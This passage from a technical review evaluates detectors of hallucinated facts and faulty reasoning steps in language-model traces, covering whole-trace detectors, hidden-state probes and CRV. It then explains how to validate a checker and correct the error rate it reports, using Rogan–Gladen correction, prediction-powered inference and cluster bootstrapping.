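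Results also vary a lot between studies that use the same detector, model and question set. Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 81.8 for RACE on TriviaQA with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Zhang and colleagues got 49.9 with the same model and dataset, which is about chance. For RACE on TruthfulQA with Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues report 67.6 and Fang and colleagues report 80.8. RHD scored between 50.5 and 65.2 in the two later studies, well below most of its original results, though those came from different data.

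Small test sets explain some of the variation. Both later studies tested on a quarter of the questions, about 200 for TruthfulQA. If half of those answers are wrong, chance alone can easily move an AUROC of 80 up or down by six points. Chance can't explain a 32-point difference on TriviaQA, where the test set is much larger. Differences in sampling, answer marking or software are more likely causes, so researchers should test a detector on their own traces before relying on a published score.

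### Removing the answer as a clue

A detector can predict wrong answers well without using the reasoning. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests for this. FORCE replaces the final answer in every sample with the correct one, in a standard format, and leaves the reasoning unchanged. REMOVE deletes the steps that state the answer. Both tests keep each response's original label, so a wrong response still counts as wrong after FORCE corrects its answer.

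Suppose a detector's AUROC falls from 80 to 50 under FORCE. The reasoning is the same as before, so the detector must have been getting its useful information from the answer. A detector that only compares answers will always fall to 50, because all the samples now give the same answer. A detector that fails this test could still be good at finding wrong answers, but its original score was no evidence that it could assess reasoning.

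Zollicoffer and colleagues tested eight detectors on ten samples per question from five models. The questions came from MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), a task about tracking objects as they change places, and CausalT5K (cause and effect). The first two columns of figures average their AUROCs over all 20 combinations of model and question set, and the last covers only MATH-500:

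| Detector | What it compares | FORCE | REMOVE | REMOVE, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match repetition | Identical answers | 50.0 | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| Semantic negentropy | Groups of samples with the same meaning | 50.0 | 53.6 | 66.6 |
| Non-contradiction | Contradictions between samples | 54.6 | 54.8 | 68.1 |
| BERTScore consistency | Similarity of wording in context | 57.2 | 56.3 | 64.4 |
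| Cosine similarity | Overall similarity of meaning | 56.7 | 56.9 | 72.2 |
| Semantic embedding uncertainty | Overall similarity of meaning | 52.6 | 57.4 | 69.8 |
| RACE | Reasoning and answers | 53.1 | 59.7 | 70.2 |
| TRACT | Style and vocabulary of the reasoning | 67.2 | 68.0 | 73.8 |

RACE's scores vary widely around their averages. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC on the object-tracking task was 76.2 under FORCE and 54.7 under REMOVE. On GPQA Diamond, it was 24.3 under FORCE and 59.0 under REMOVE. An AUROC of 24.3 means that in about three out of four pairs of one right and one wrong response, RACE gave the right response the higher error score.

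FORCE may be a somewhat unfair test of RACE because it creates responses that no model wrote, such as a trace whose reasoning leads to 43 but whose final answer is 44. RACE explicitly measures how well the reasoning fits the answer, so its score should change when the two don't match, and that change doesn't prove that the score was independent of the reasoning. REMOVE is the fairer test. RACE averaged 59.7 on it, so it does use some information from the trace, but much less than its original results suggest.

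Zollicoffer and colleagues also tested how each detector's score changed on GPQA Diamond as they revealed more of the trace. The scores from RACE and exact-match repetition changed most when the final answer appeared. The scores from several similarity-based detectors changed a lot during the first few steps and little after that.

### TRACT: a detector based on style

TRACT, Zollicoffer and colleagues' own detector, uses no hidden states, other models or knowledge of the subject. It discards the steps that announce the answer and calculates eleven simple features in three groups:

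- **Coherence:** the number of question marks, the number of words per step, and how often a step is no longer than the one before.
- **Structure:** whether hedging words such as "maybe" become more common, how many steps contain a colon, the length of the longest step, the number of steps in the longest sample, and whether step lengths become more erratic.
- **Content:** how much the words differ between samples at the middle and at the end, and how often consecutive steps mention the same name.

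Most of these features raise the error score. Colons and a single long step lower it, because Zollicoffer and colleagues take them as signs of organised or concentrated work. TRACT puts the features on a common scale, limits extreme values and weights the features within each group equally.

The coherence and content groups are less reliable in ordinary prose, where a question may be part of a careful explanation. TRACT therefore multiplies them by 1 − α, where

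α = exp(−(w − 28)² / 100)

and w is the average number of words per step. At 28 words, α is 1 and the two groups have no effect. At 14 words, α is 0.14, so they keep 86% of their weight. The formula is symmetrical, which has an odd result. At 45 words per step, α is only 0.06 and the groups count almost fully again, even though the text is wordier still.

TRACT is stable under FORCE and REMOVE partly because it discards the announced answer before scoring the trace. It may still pick up the answer from the rest of the trace. In mathematics, the last step before the announcement often states the result, so comparing the final words of different samples can amount to comparing their answers. The content features alone reached 80.3 on MATH-500. Deleting the result wherever it appears in the trace would be a stricter test than REMOVE.

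Even with this caveat, TRACT's averages of 67 and 68 are better than those of the other detectors. It scored below chance for only one of the 20 combinations, Amazon's Nova Pro on object tracking. Combining it with whichever other detector paired best with it raised its average on unmodified traces by 5 to 20 points, depending on the model. Zollicoffer and colleagues take this as evidence that the detectors complement each other. But they measure the gain against TRACT alone, so much of it could come from the other detector's access to the answers.

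### Which claims about reading the reasoning survive

The best-supported claim is that a trace contains some information, beyond the announced answer, about whether that answer is right. On MATH-500, seven of the eight detectors averaged at least 64 under REMOVE. On the other three question sets, the evidence is much weaker for every detector except TRACT. A simple score based on hedging, step lengths and shared vocabulary matches or beats more elaborate methods, so a good result doesn't show that a detector evaluates the argument in a trace.

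Claims that these detectors assess the quality of the reasoning are weakly supported. RACE's advantage over comparing answers is only a few points, and its results change greatly when the answer changes. The FORCE and REMOVE tests did not include ARS, Reasoning Denoiser or RHD. ARS works directly on the hidden state of the answer, so it doesn't judge the steps. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that passing both tests doesn't prove that a detector verifies the logic. TRACT doesn't verify it, since it would give a low error score to a calm, well-organised trace full of invented dates if the other samples were similar.

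None of these results shows that a whole-trace detector can find factual errors in traces that reach a right answer. Researchers could test this by using only such traces, with labels from source checks, recomputed calculations or experts. A detector then couldn't score well just by telling right answers from wrong ones. The hardest part of *ProcessBench* would be a good place to start, since about half of its right-answer solutions contain a faulty step.

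## Detectors that locate the faulty step from hidden states

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states for reasoning steps labelled as correct or faulty. Given the hidden state for a new step, it estimates the probability that the step is faulty. Unlike a whole-trace detector, it can locate the sentence where the reasoning went wrong.

The simplest kind, logistic regression, multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

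p(faulty) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Suppose the hidden state is two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and a constant of −1.1. The sum is 1.6 + 0.5 − 1.1 = 1.0, and the probability is 0.73. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation still takes almost no time.

A probe adds very little computation at run time because the model already computes its hidden states when it writes the trace. A web check needs a search for each claim, and a critic requires running a second large model over the whole trace. Most of the effort in using a probe goes into labelling the steps needed to train it. As with RHD, outside researchers can use a probe only on open-weight models. Someone with only the text of a trace can run it through an open model and probe that, but the hidden states then reflect how the open model processes the text, not what the original model computed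 while writing it.

### A score for the step and a score for the trace so far

If a trace places Everest in Arizona and later corrects the error, a useful detector should flag the false sentence and then register the correction. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that gives two scores after each sentence. The step score is the probability that the sentence introduces incorrect or unsupported information. The prefix score is the probability that errors dominate the reasoning up to that point.

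For each sentence, the detector averages the hidden states of its tokens, giving the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first because later tokens reflect more of the sentence. One probe turns this average, z, into the step score. A second probe takes both the average and the step score:

prefix score at step t = g(z at step t, step score at step t).

The formula doesn't include the previous prefix score. It relies on the hidden states for information about earlier steps, since each one depends on all the text before it.

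Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled every sentence twice, once for the sentence itself and once for the reasoning so far. The second probe learns from the labels for the reasoning so far, with extra weight on the last one. Training also adds a penalty whenever the step score is higher than the prefix score:

penalty = (step score − prefix score)² × (step score)².

A step score of 0.9 and a prefix score of 0.4 give a penalty of 0.20. Scores of 0.5 and 0 are just as far apart but give a penalty of only 0.06, so high step scores raise the prefix score much more than low ones do. This penalty doesn't apply when the prefix score is higher than the step score. In the examples that Lu and colleagues show, the prefix score rose quickly after an error and fell only after several correct steps.

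They tested three models on multi-step questions from existing datasets. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, with all the questions combined:

| Model | Older probe (SAPLMA), each step | Step score | Prefix score, all steps | Prefix score, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.0 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 90.9 | 93.3 | 88.0 | 92.2 |

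The step scores are good, but they are least useful early in the trace. With a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probes caught about a third of the faulty steps in the first third of a trace, compared with over 80% in the last third. At the last step, accuracy for Llama was 78.0%, but calling every trace wrong would have been 73.5% accurate, because that share of the model's answers was wrong. On DeepSeek, where about half the answers were wrong, last-step accuracy was 87.5%.

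The labels favour errors that affect the answer. Lu and colleagues told Claude whether the final answer was right and, if it was wrong, asked it to find the step where the reasoning went wrong. They also discarded any trace whose last prefix label didn't match the answer. The Curie trace never corrects its claim that she shared the 1911 prize, but its last prefix label would have to be "correct" because its answer, 44, is right. The prefix score therefore mostly predicts, at each point in the trace, whether the final answer will be right, and the step score is better for finding factual errors. Experts agreed with more than 96% of the labels in a 5% sample, but the researchers had already removed inconsistent traces.

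### Measuring movement between steps

In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) look at how the hidden state changes from one step to the next. They assume that it changes fairly smoothly during correct reasoning and that the first error causes a sudden jump. Their "transport cost" is the average squared distance between the change at one step and the changes found in correct reasoning.

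The method averages the last-layer hidden states within each step and reduces the average to 16 numbers, chosen to separate first errors from correct steps as much as possible. It then calculates the step's position in this 16-dimensional space, the change in position since the previous step, how much that change differs from the one before it, how much the position has moved recently, and whether the direction of movement has shifted. For example, if four steps had one-dimensional positions of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 4.0, the last change would be 2.6 and the one before it 0.2, so the change would have grown by 2.4.

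A small neural network turns these measurements into a probability for each step. The predicted first error is the first step to reach a threshold, so with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5, it would be step 3. Using the first crossing makes sense because later steps can look like correct ones again. In the reduced space, 83.9% of first errors fell more than one standard deviation from the correct steps, but only 41.1% of the steps after an error did.

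This version, called the teacher, measures every step relative to the average of the correct steps in the same trace, so it needs the labels even at test time. Alvarez and Baheri present it as an upper bound on what the hidden states reveal, but the labels alone can produce a high score, even if the hidden states contain no information about errors. If only one step is correct, that step is the average, so its distance from the average is zero. With two correct steps and completely random hidden states, the faulty steps' squared distance from the average would be, on average, three times that of the correct steps.

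The student, which is the usable version, is a recurrent network trained on the step labels and the teacher's probabilities. It needs only the hidden states from one pass of the language model over the trace, but it reads them in both directions, so it can't run until the trace is finished.

Two of the four test sets, *ProcessBench* and PRM800K, have human step labels. The other two are HaluEval, a collection of generated hallucinations, and TruthfulQA. Alvarez and Baheri count every step after the first error as faulty, so an eight-step trace with an error at step 3 has six faulty steps. A detector can therefore do better than chance just by giving later steps higher scores. In each cell below, the first figure is the AUROC for steps and the second is the percentage accuracy in locating the first error:

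| Test set | Token entropy | Linear probe | Student | Student trained only on the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ProcessBench* | 57.1 / 46.3 | 67.8 / 24.4 | 75.0 / 34.4 | 62.5 / 38.7 |
| PRM800K | 54.5 / 43.8 | 91.3 / 68.8 | 99.8 / 92.9 | 51.3 / 9.7 |
| HaluEval | 50.8 / 42.3 | 78.6 / 68.7 | 88.4 / 78.6 | 58.3 / 59.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 64.4 / 68.5 | 90.0 / 89.3 | 96.5 / 96.8 | 51.4 / 50.4 |

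On *ProcessBench*, the student was worse at locating the first error than token entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each next token. The student's 99.8 on PRM800K is hard to accept as a measure of mathematical judgement, since even trained annotators disagree about such labels. The score fell to 51.3 when the student had trained only on the other datasets, so the student had probably learned something specific to PRM800K, such as its format or where errors tend to appear.

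In transfer across datasets, the teacher's AUROC fell from 91.0 to 59.2 on ProcessBench and from 98.5 to 69.0 on PRM800K, but it fell much less on HaluEval and TruthfulQA. Alvarez and Baheri nonetheless describe the transfer as stable.

The student also failed when moved to another language model. A student trained on Qwen scored 93.6 on Qwen, 39.1 on Llama and 35.4 on Mistral. Different models arrange their hidden states differently, but a researcher can train a new probe for each one. This failure is less of a problem because training a new probe is much easier than labeling examples of every kind of question that a model might receive.

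Alvarez and Baheri prove that their first-crossing rule works if the first error causes a large enough jump, but the guarantee weakens with every correct step before the error. If each correct step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector will stop too early 9% of the time when the first error is at step 10, and 63% of the time when it is at step 100.

### Probes for facts and text checks for logic

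Song, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* that internal-state probes are good at detecting factual errors but miss faulty logic, while checks of the written reasoning do the opposite. A probe might detect a model's weak memory of a fact. A text check can test whether one sentence follows from another, but may pass a consistent argument built on a false premise.

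Their main evidence compares HaloScope, which uses internal states, with V-STaR, which checks the written reasoning. The table gives AUROC:

| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HaloScope | 79.3 | 81.5 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | V-STaR | 63.9 | 71.1 | 76.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | HaloScope | 78.6 | 77.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | V-STaR | 61.3 | 68.8 | 74.4 |

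The pattern is clear for these two methods but doesn't hold for all probes. SAPLMA, which also uses internal states, scored between 57 and 62 on all three sets with both models. HaloScope scored well above chance in mathematics, so it can detect some errors there. Combining internal states with the written reasoning gave the best result in every column, about two to five points above the best single method.

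These tests also don't show which kind of statement in a trace a probe can check. Song and colleagues limited outputs to 300 tokens and labelled whole answers. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, and experts settled disagreements. A model can get a mathematics problem wrong by misremembering a formula, or a factual question wrong by making a bad inference, so these labels don't separate factual errors from logical ones. Finding out which kind of statement a probe can check would require labelling facts and logic separately in the same traces, as in REVEAL.

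### Falsehood, difficulty and confidence

A probe trained on whether final answers are correct may be detecting hard questions instead of false statements. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression probe on 100 competition mathematics problems, labelling each trace by whether its answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC on 200 new problems was 95.3. In a test on 89 traces, the hidden state after only the first step gave an AUROC of 78.7, compared with 80.0 for the full trace.

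Yuan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model internally detects its own errors. But the first step usually comes before the error, when the model hasn't yet written a false statement for the probe to identify. A classifier that saw only the wording of the first step scored 59.0, and they conclude that the signal is not apparent from the text. That comparison favours the probe, because the hidden state also reflects the question.

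The study compared right and wrong traces for the same problem, which removes most of the effect of problem difficulty. For Qwen2.5-3B, wrong traces had an average error score of 0.48 and right ones 0.28, across 18 problems with both kinds of trace. The difference was similar or larger for two other models but much smaller for Qwen2.5-14B (0.50 against 0.45). For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model in the study, right traces scored slightly higher than wrong ones, although only 14 problems had both kinds of trace.

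Another experiment used the probe to choose the best of 12 traces for each problem. With Qwen2.5-3B, its choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. The probe therefore seems much better at recognising problems the model will fail than at choosing between attempts at the same problem.

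When Yuan and colleagues asked the model to rate its confidence out of 5, wrong traces averaged 4.55 and right ones 4.87. For 65% of the wrong traces, the model rated its confidence at 4 or higher, but the probe gave an error score above 0.5. A probe can therefore catch some failures that the model's stated confidence would not reveal.

Like detectors that compare samples, a probe may miss a false claim that the model has firmly learned, because the hidden states may look like those for a true claim. A direct test would compare the probe's sensitivity on false claims that the model repeats in every sample with its sensitivity on false claims that vary between samples. None of these studies includes such a test.

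### Trace length as a baseline

Errors may be easier to locate from how far through a trace they usually occur than from the model's hidden states. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on hard mathematics problems with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They restarted the model from successive points in each trace that ended in a wrong answer and looked for the first step from which it almost never reached the right answer. This step typically came about 70% to 75% of the way through.

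They compared their probes with a rule that picks a step using only the length of the trace. For example, the rule might choose step 28 in every 41-step trace. On 2,289 traces from the smaller model, a probe trained to find the fatal step didn't beat this rule in any of ten runs. An average of five probes beat it under one of two training settings. With the larger model, the only probe they tested for this was worse than the rule in all five runs.

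The probe for predicting wrong answers had an AUROC of 81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 77 to 78. At a cutoff of 0.5, the probe missed 81% of the larger model's traces that contained a fatal step.

These results don't rule out a good probe for false statements. Like other labels based on sampled continuations, these measure a step's utility, not its truth. They are also noisy, since they depend on only 4 to 16 continuations from each point. In addition, for about half the traces, the hidden state used for the last step came from an earlier one. Still, a length rule is easy to compute, so anyone who claims that a probe can locate errors should show that the probe beats one. Alvarez and Baheri's baselines don't include one.

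### Following the computation behind a step

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* describes CRV, a method that examines how the model computed a step, not just the hidden state. It replaces parts of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders, which approximate the same calculations using features that people can often interpret. For each step, CRV builds a graph of which features influenced one another and the output. A classifier then uses properties of the graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected, to predict whether the step is faulty.

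A program labelled the steps in the arithmetic and true-or-false logic problems, and Llama 3.3 70B labelled those in GSM8K, with some manual checks. The AUROCs were:

| Method | Arithmetic | True-or-false logic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 54.2 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Best other method | 76.5 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| CRV | 92.5 | 75.9 | 70.2 |

The ordinary probe was close to chance on CRV's dataset, although similar probes did well in tests by Lu and colleagues and by Alvarez and Baheri. One likely reason is that the dataset leaves out every step after the first error, so recognising that a trace has already gone wrong doesn't improve a probe's score. The models and tasks also differ, so this may not be the whole explanation.

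Experiments with CRV give some evidence that its signal reflects the model's calculation. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then wrote "7 × 14 = 98", multiplying too early. Recomputing that equation would miss the mistake because the equation is true. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced the mistake to a feature associated with multiplication. When they switched that feature off, the model wrote "14 + 7 = 21" and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak, but two successful repairs don't show how often this would work.

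CRV transfers poorly. After training on arithmetic, its AUROC on GSM8K was 57.0, though training on all three datasets raised it to 70.6. To catch 95% of the faulty steps, it would also have to flag 37% of the correct arithmetic steps and 80% of the correct GSM8K steps. Its developers say it takes too much computation for routine checking, so it lacks the main practical advantage of an ordinary probe.

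## Testing a checker and correcting the rate it gives

When CRV is set to catch 95% of the faulty GSM8K steps, it would flag about 82% of all steps even if only 10% were faulty. Most checkers distort the error rate less, but none is perfect, so a researcher needs to know how often a checker misses errors and how often it raises false alarms before publishing the error rate it gives.

### Drawing a validation sample

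Suppose a checker has judged 10,000 claims, flagging 1,000 and passing 9,000. The researcher draws 200 claims at random from each group, shuffles them together and has people label them. The labelling should be blind, meaning that the annotators don't see the checker's verdicts. In this invented example, the results are:

| Checker's verdict | Labelled false | Labelled true | Estimated false, all claims | Estimated true, all claims |
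|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 40 | 800 | 200 |
| Passed | 6 | 194 | 270 | 8,730 |

Each flagged claim in the sample represents 5 claims and each passed claim represents 45, which gives the last two columns. Sensitivity is therefore 800 out of 1,070, or 75%, and specificity is 8,730 out of 8,930, or 98%. Without this weighting, the sample would wrongly give a sensitivity of 96% (160 out of 166) and a specificity of 83% (194 out of 234).

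The flagged half of the sample gives the checker's precision, 80%, but does not show how many errors the checker missed.

Even with both halves, the sensitivity is uncertain. Finding 6 false claims among 200 is compatible with a true share of roughly 1% to 6%, so the sensitivity could be from about 60% to 90%. It would be better to use more of the labels on passed claims, since each missed error found there has a large effect on the estimate.

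A simple random sample of all the claims needs no weights, but it may contain very few errors. If 3% of claims are false, a sample of 400 will include only about 12 false ones. In any design, the researcher should exclude claims they used to write the checker's prompt or set its threshold, because the checker will probably do better on those than on new ones.

### What 20 correct labels can establish

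After their hand check of 20 verdicts, ten of each kind, found no mistakes, Gekhman and colleagues put their verifier's accuracy at about 100%.

If a verifier's labels of one kind are each right with probability a, the chance that ten out of ten are right is a¹⁰, which is about 5% when a is 0.74. Ten out of ten therefore supports only an accuracy above about 74% for that kind of label, at one-sided 95% confidence. At the same confidence, a researcher would need 59 labels without a mistake to support an accuracy above 95%, and 299 to support one above 99%.

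The sample was also selected by the verifier's verdicts, so the 74% isn't a lower limit on sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the verifier had correctly labelled 100 of 1,000 facts as incorrect, but 26% of the other 900 were also false. It would have caught 100 errors and missed 234, a sensitivity of 30%. This is close to the worst case, and nothing suggests the verifier was that poor, but 20 labels are too few to rule it out.

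### Correcting the observed rate

The statements that a checker flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms. If θ is the true error rate, the observed rate is

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

observed rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for θ gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

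This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

A published error rate can depend heavily on the checker's specificity. Atmakuru and Goyal report that 32% of the sentences in Qwen3-8B's traces on trivia questions contained a hallucinated fact, with GPT-4.1-mini as the checker. Suppose, for illustration, that the checker's sensitivity was 85%. With a specificity of 90%, the true rate would be (0.32 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1), or 29%. With a specificity of 75%, it would be 12%. At 68%, false alarms would account for the whole 32%.

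The uncorrected rate can also be too low. With a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, false alarms and missed errors cancel out when 40% of the sentences are faulty. The checker reports too many errors when the true share is lower, and too few when it is higher. Lee and colleagues point out that a model can therefore appear to improve because of the checker's mistakes.

The corrected rate is uncertain partly because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Its standard error is approximately

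√[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1),

where p is the observed rate among n sentences, Se is the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ faulty sentences, and Sp is the specificity, estimated from m₀ correct ones. Suppose people label 400 random sentences, and the checker flags 102 of the 120 faulty ones and passes 252 of the 280 correct ones. If it also flags 32% of 2,220 unlabelled sentences, the corrected rate is 29%, with a 95% interval of about ±4.9 points. Ignoring the uncertainty in the correction would give the uncorrected 32% an interval of only ±1.9 points, which would be precise but centred on the wrong number.

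Lee and colleagues tested a version of this interval, adjusted slightly for small samples, in 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates. It contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never contained it at all but a few rates.

### When the correction makes things worse

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses at random. When J is small, a slight mistake in the estimated sensitivity or specificity causes a large mistake in the corrected rate.

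*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that comparisons between models can be badly wrong when researchers validate a judge on one model's output and reuse the result for another. It compares the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 13 points behind. Correcting both models with the same sensitivity and specificity put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points.

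The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). Validating it separately on each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to be useful.

These judgements concerned final answers, but the same problem could easily affect traces. A checker may detect one model's errors more readily than another's, or do better on the tidy traces a model writes after training than on its earlier ones. Anyone comparing error rates should validate the checker on each model and report J for both. If J is close to zero, no formula can correct the comparison, so it's better to use another checker or rely on human labels.

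### False alarms add up over a trace

A low false-alarm rate per claim can become a high one per trace. Suppose a trace contains 20 claims, all true, and the checker wrongly flags each with a probability of 5%. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Gekhman and colleagues counted a trace as faulty if it contained at least one false claim. Under that rule, the checker would mark about 64% of such traces as faulty.

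| True claims in the trace | Clean traces marked faulty |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

To keep false alarms to 5% of traces with 20 claims, the checker could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of true claims, or one in 390.

In practice, false alarms tend to occur together. If a trace is about an obscure village, for example, a web search may find no evidence for any of its claims. In the extreme case, where the checker flags either every claim in a clean trace or none, it would mark only 5% of clean traces as faulty. The real figure is probably between 5% and 64%, and the rate per claim isn't enough to work it out.

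A sample of single facts therefore doesn't validate a label for whole traces. To validate that kind of label, people have to label complete traces, including some that the checker passed. The researcher can then calculate sensitivity and specificity for traces and use them in the correction. It's best to do this separately for short and long traces, because the chance of a false alarm rises with length.

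### Sentences from one trace are not independent

A model that is unreliable on a subject will probably get several facts about it wrong in the same trace, and one false premise can cause errors in later sentences. Ten sentences from one trace are therefore less informative than one sentence from each of ten traces. The usual formula for a confidence interval ignores this because it treats sentences as independent.

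Suppose 200 traces contain 2,620 sentences, about 13 each, and the checker flags 32% of them. Treating the sentences as independent gives a 95% interval of

±1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 / 2,620) = ±1.8 points.

The correlation between sentences in the same trace, ρ, multiplies the variance by about 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of sentences per trace. If we assume ρ is 0.2, the variance is 3.4 times as large and the interval is about ±3.3 points. The 2,620 sentences provide only as much information as about 770 independent ones. Neither interval accounts for the checker's mistakes.

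*Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) used face recognition and a limited number of human labels to estimate how often the Japanese prime minister appeared on screen in television news. The 67,062 frames came from only 2,266 broadcasts, and frames from the same broadcast were highly correlated (0.71). When the calculation ignored this correlation, intervals that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time contained it only 25% to 54% of the time. Sentences in a trace are probably less alike than successive video frames, so the effect should be smaller, but researchers can measure the correlation rather than assume this.

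A simple solution is to resample by question, using a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw questions at random from the original set, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, include all its traces, sentences and human labels.
3. Recalculate the sensitivity, the specificity and the corrected rate.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

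Resampling by question is better than resampling by trace because traces on the same question tend to share errors. Gekhman and colleagues had 200,000 traces but only 2,000 questions, and a hundred attempts at one hard question may all contain the same false date. When comparing two models on the same questions, the researcher should resample both models' traces for a question together. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide from economics, describes this kind of bootstrap as suitable for a wide variety of models, and bootstrap methods as often more reliable than formulas that assume very large samples.

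### Combining human labels with the checker's verdicts

Instead of estimating sensitivity and specificity, a researcher can measure the checker's average error directly and subtract it. This is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for a yes-or-no judge:

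estimated rate = checker's rate on the unlabelled sentences − (checker's rate − human rate on the labelled sentences).

In the earlier example, the checker flagged 32% of the 2,220 unlabelled sentences. Of the 400 labelled sentences, it flagged 130 (32.5%), while people found 120 (30%) faulty. The checker's rate on the labelled sentences was therefore 2.5 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 32 − 2.5 = 29.5%.

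A refinement called PPI++ gives the checker less weight when it is less informative:

estimated rate = human rate + λ × (checker's rate on unlabelled sentences − checker's rate on labelled sentences).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the checker. The best value here is about 0.61, which gives 30 + 0.61 × (32 − 32.5), or 29.7%. The methods compare as follows, treating the sentences as independent:

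| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Checker alone, uncorrected | 32.0% | ±1.9 points |
| 400 human labels alone | 30.0% | ±4.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 29.3% | ±4.9 points |
| PPI | 29.5% | ±3.8 points |
| PPI++ | 29.7% | ±3.3 points |

Matching the precision of PPI++ with human labels alone would take about 735 labelled sentences, so the checker saves about 335 labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction does slightly worse here than ignoring the checker. Even with unlimited unlabelled sentences, its interval would shrink only to about ±4.1 points.

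Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. They tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity improves on human labels only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Many error rates per claim are probably below 17%.

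PPI doesn't require an accurate checker. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ even if the checker is biased. But the method does depend on several other assumptions:

- The labelled sentences are a random sample from the same collection as the unlabelled ones.
- The human labels are correct. If annotators miss the same errors as the checker, PPI leaves those errors out too.
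- The researcher has fixed the checker's prompt and threshold without using these labels.
- The sentences are independent, or the calculation allows for their correlation.

The first assumption fails if the labels come from a benchmark. Suppose half the benchmark's steps are faulty and the checker has the same 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity there. It would flag 47.5% of the benchmark's steps, 2.5 points too few, so PPI would raise the observed 32% to 34.5% when the true rate is 29%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give the right result, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. Chen and colleagues prefer PPI because they prove it gives more precise estimates when the labels come from the same collection as the traces under study. Since sensitivity and specificity often change between collections as well, it's safest to label a random sample of the traces under study and use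 PPI++.

For correlated data, Broska and Howes derive a version of PPI++ whose intervals contained the true figure 93% to 95% of the time in all but one setting, where few broadcasts were labelled and coverage fell to 88%. When people labelled only 5% of the frames, concentrating those labels in whole broadcasts instead of spreading them out nearly doubled the typical error. For traces, this favours labelling two sentences in each of 200 traces over labelling every sentence in 30. The method still requires choosing what to label independently of the checker's verdicts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of PPI in AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, although newer versions relax this assumption.

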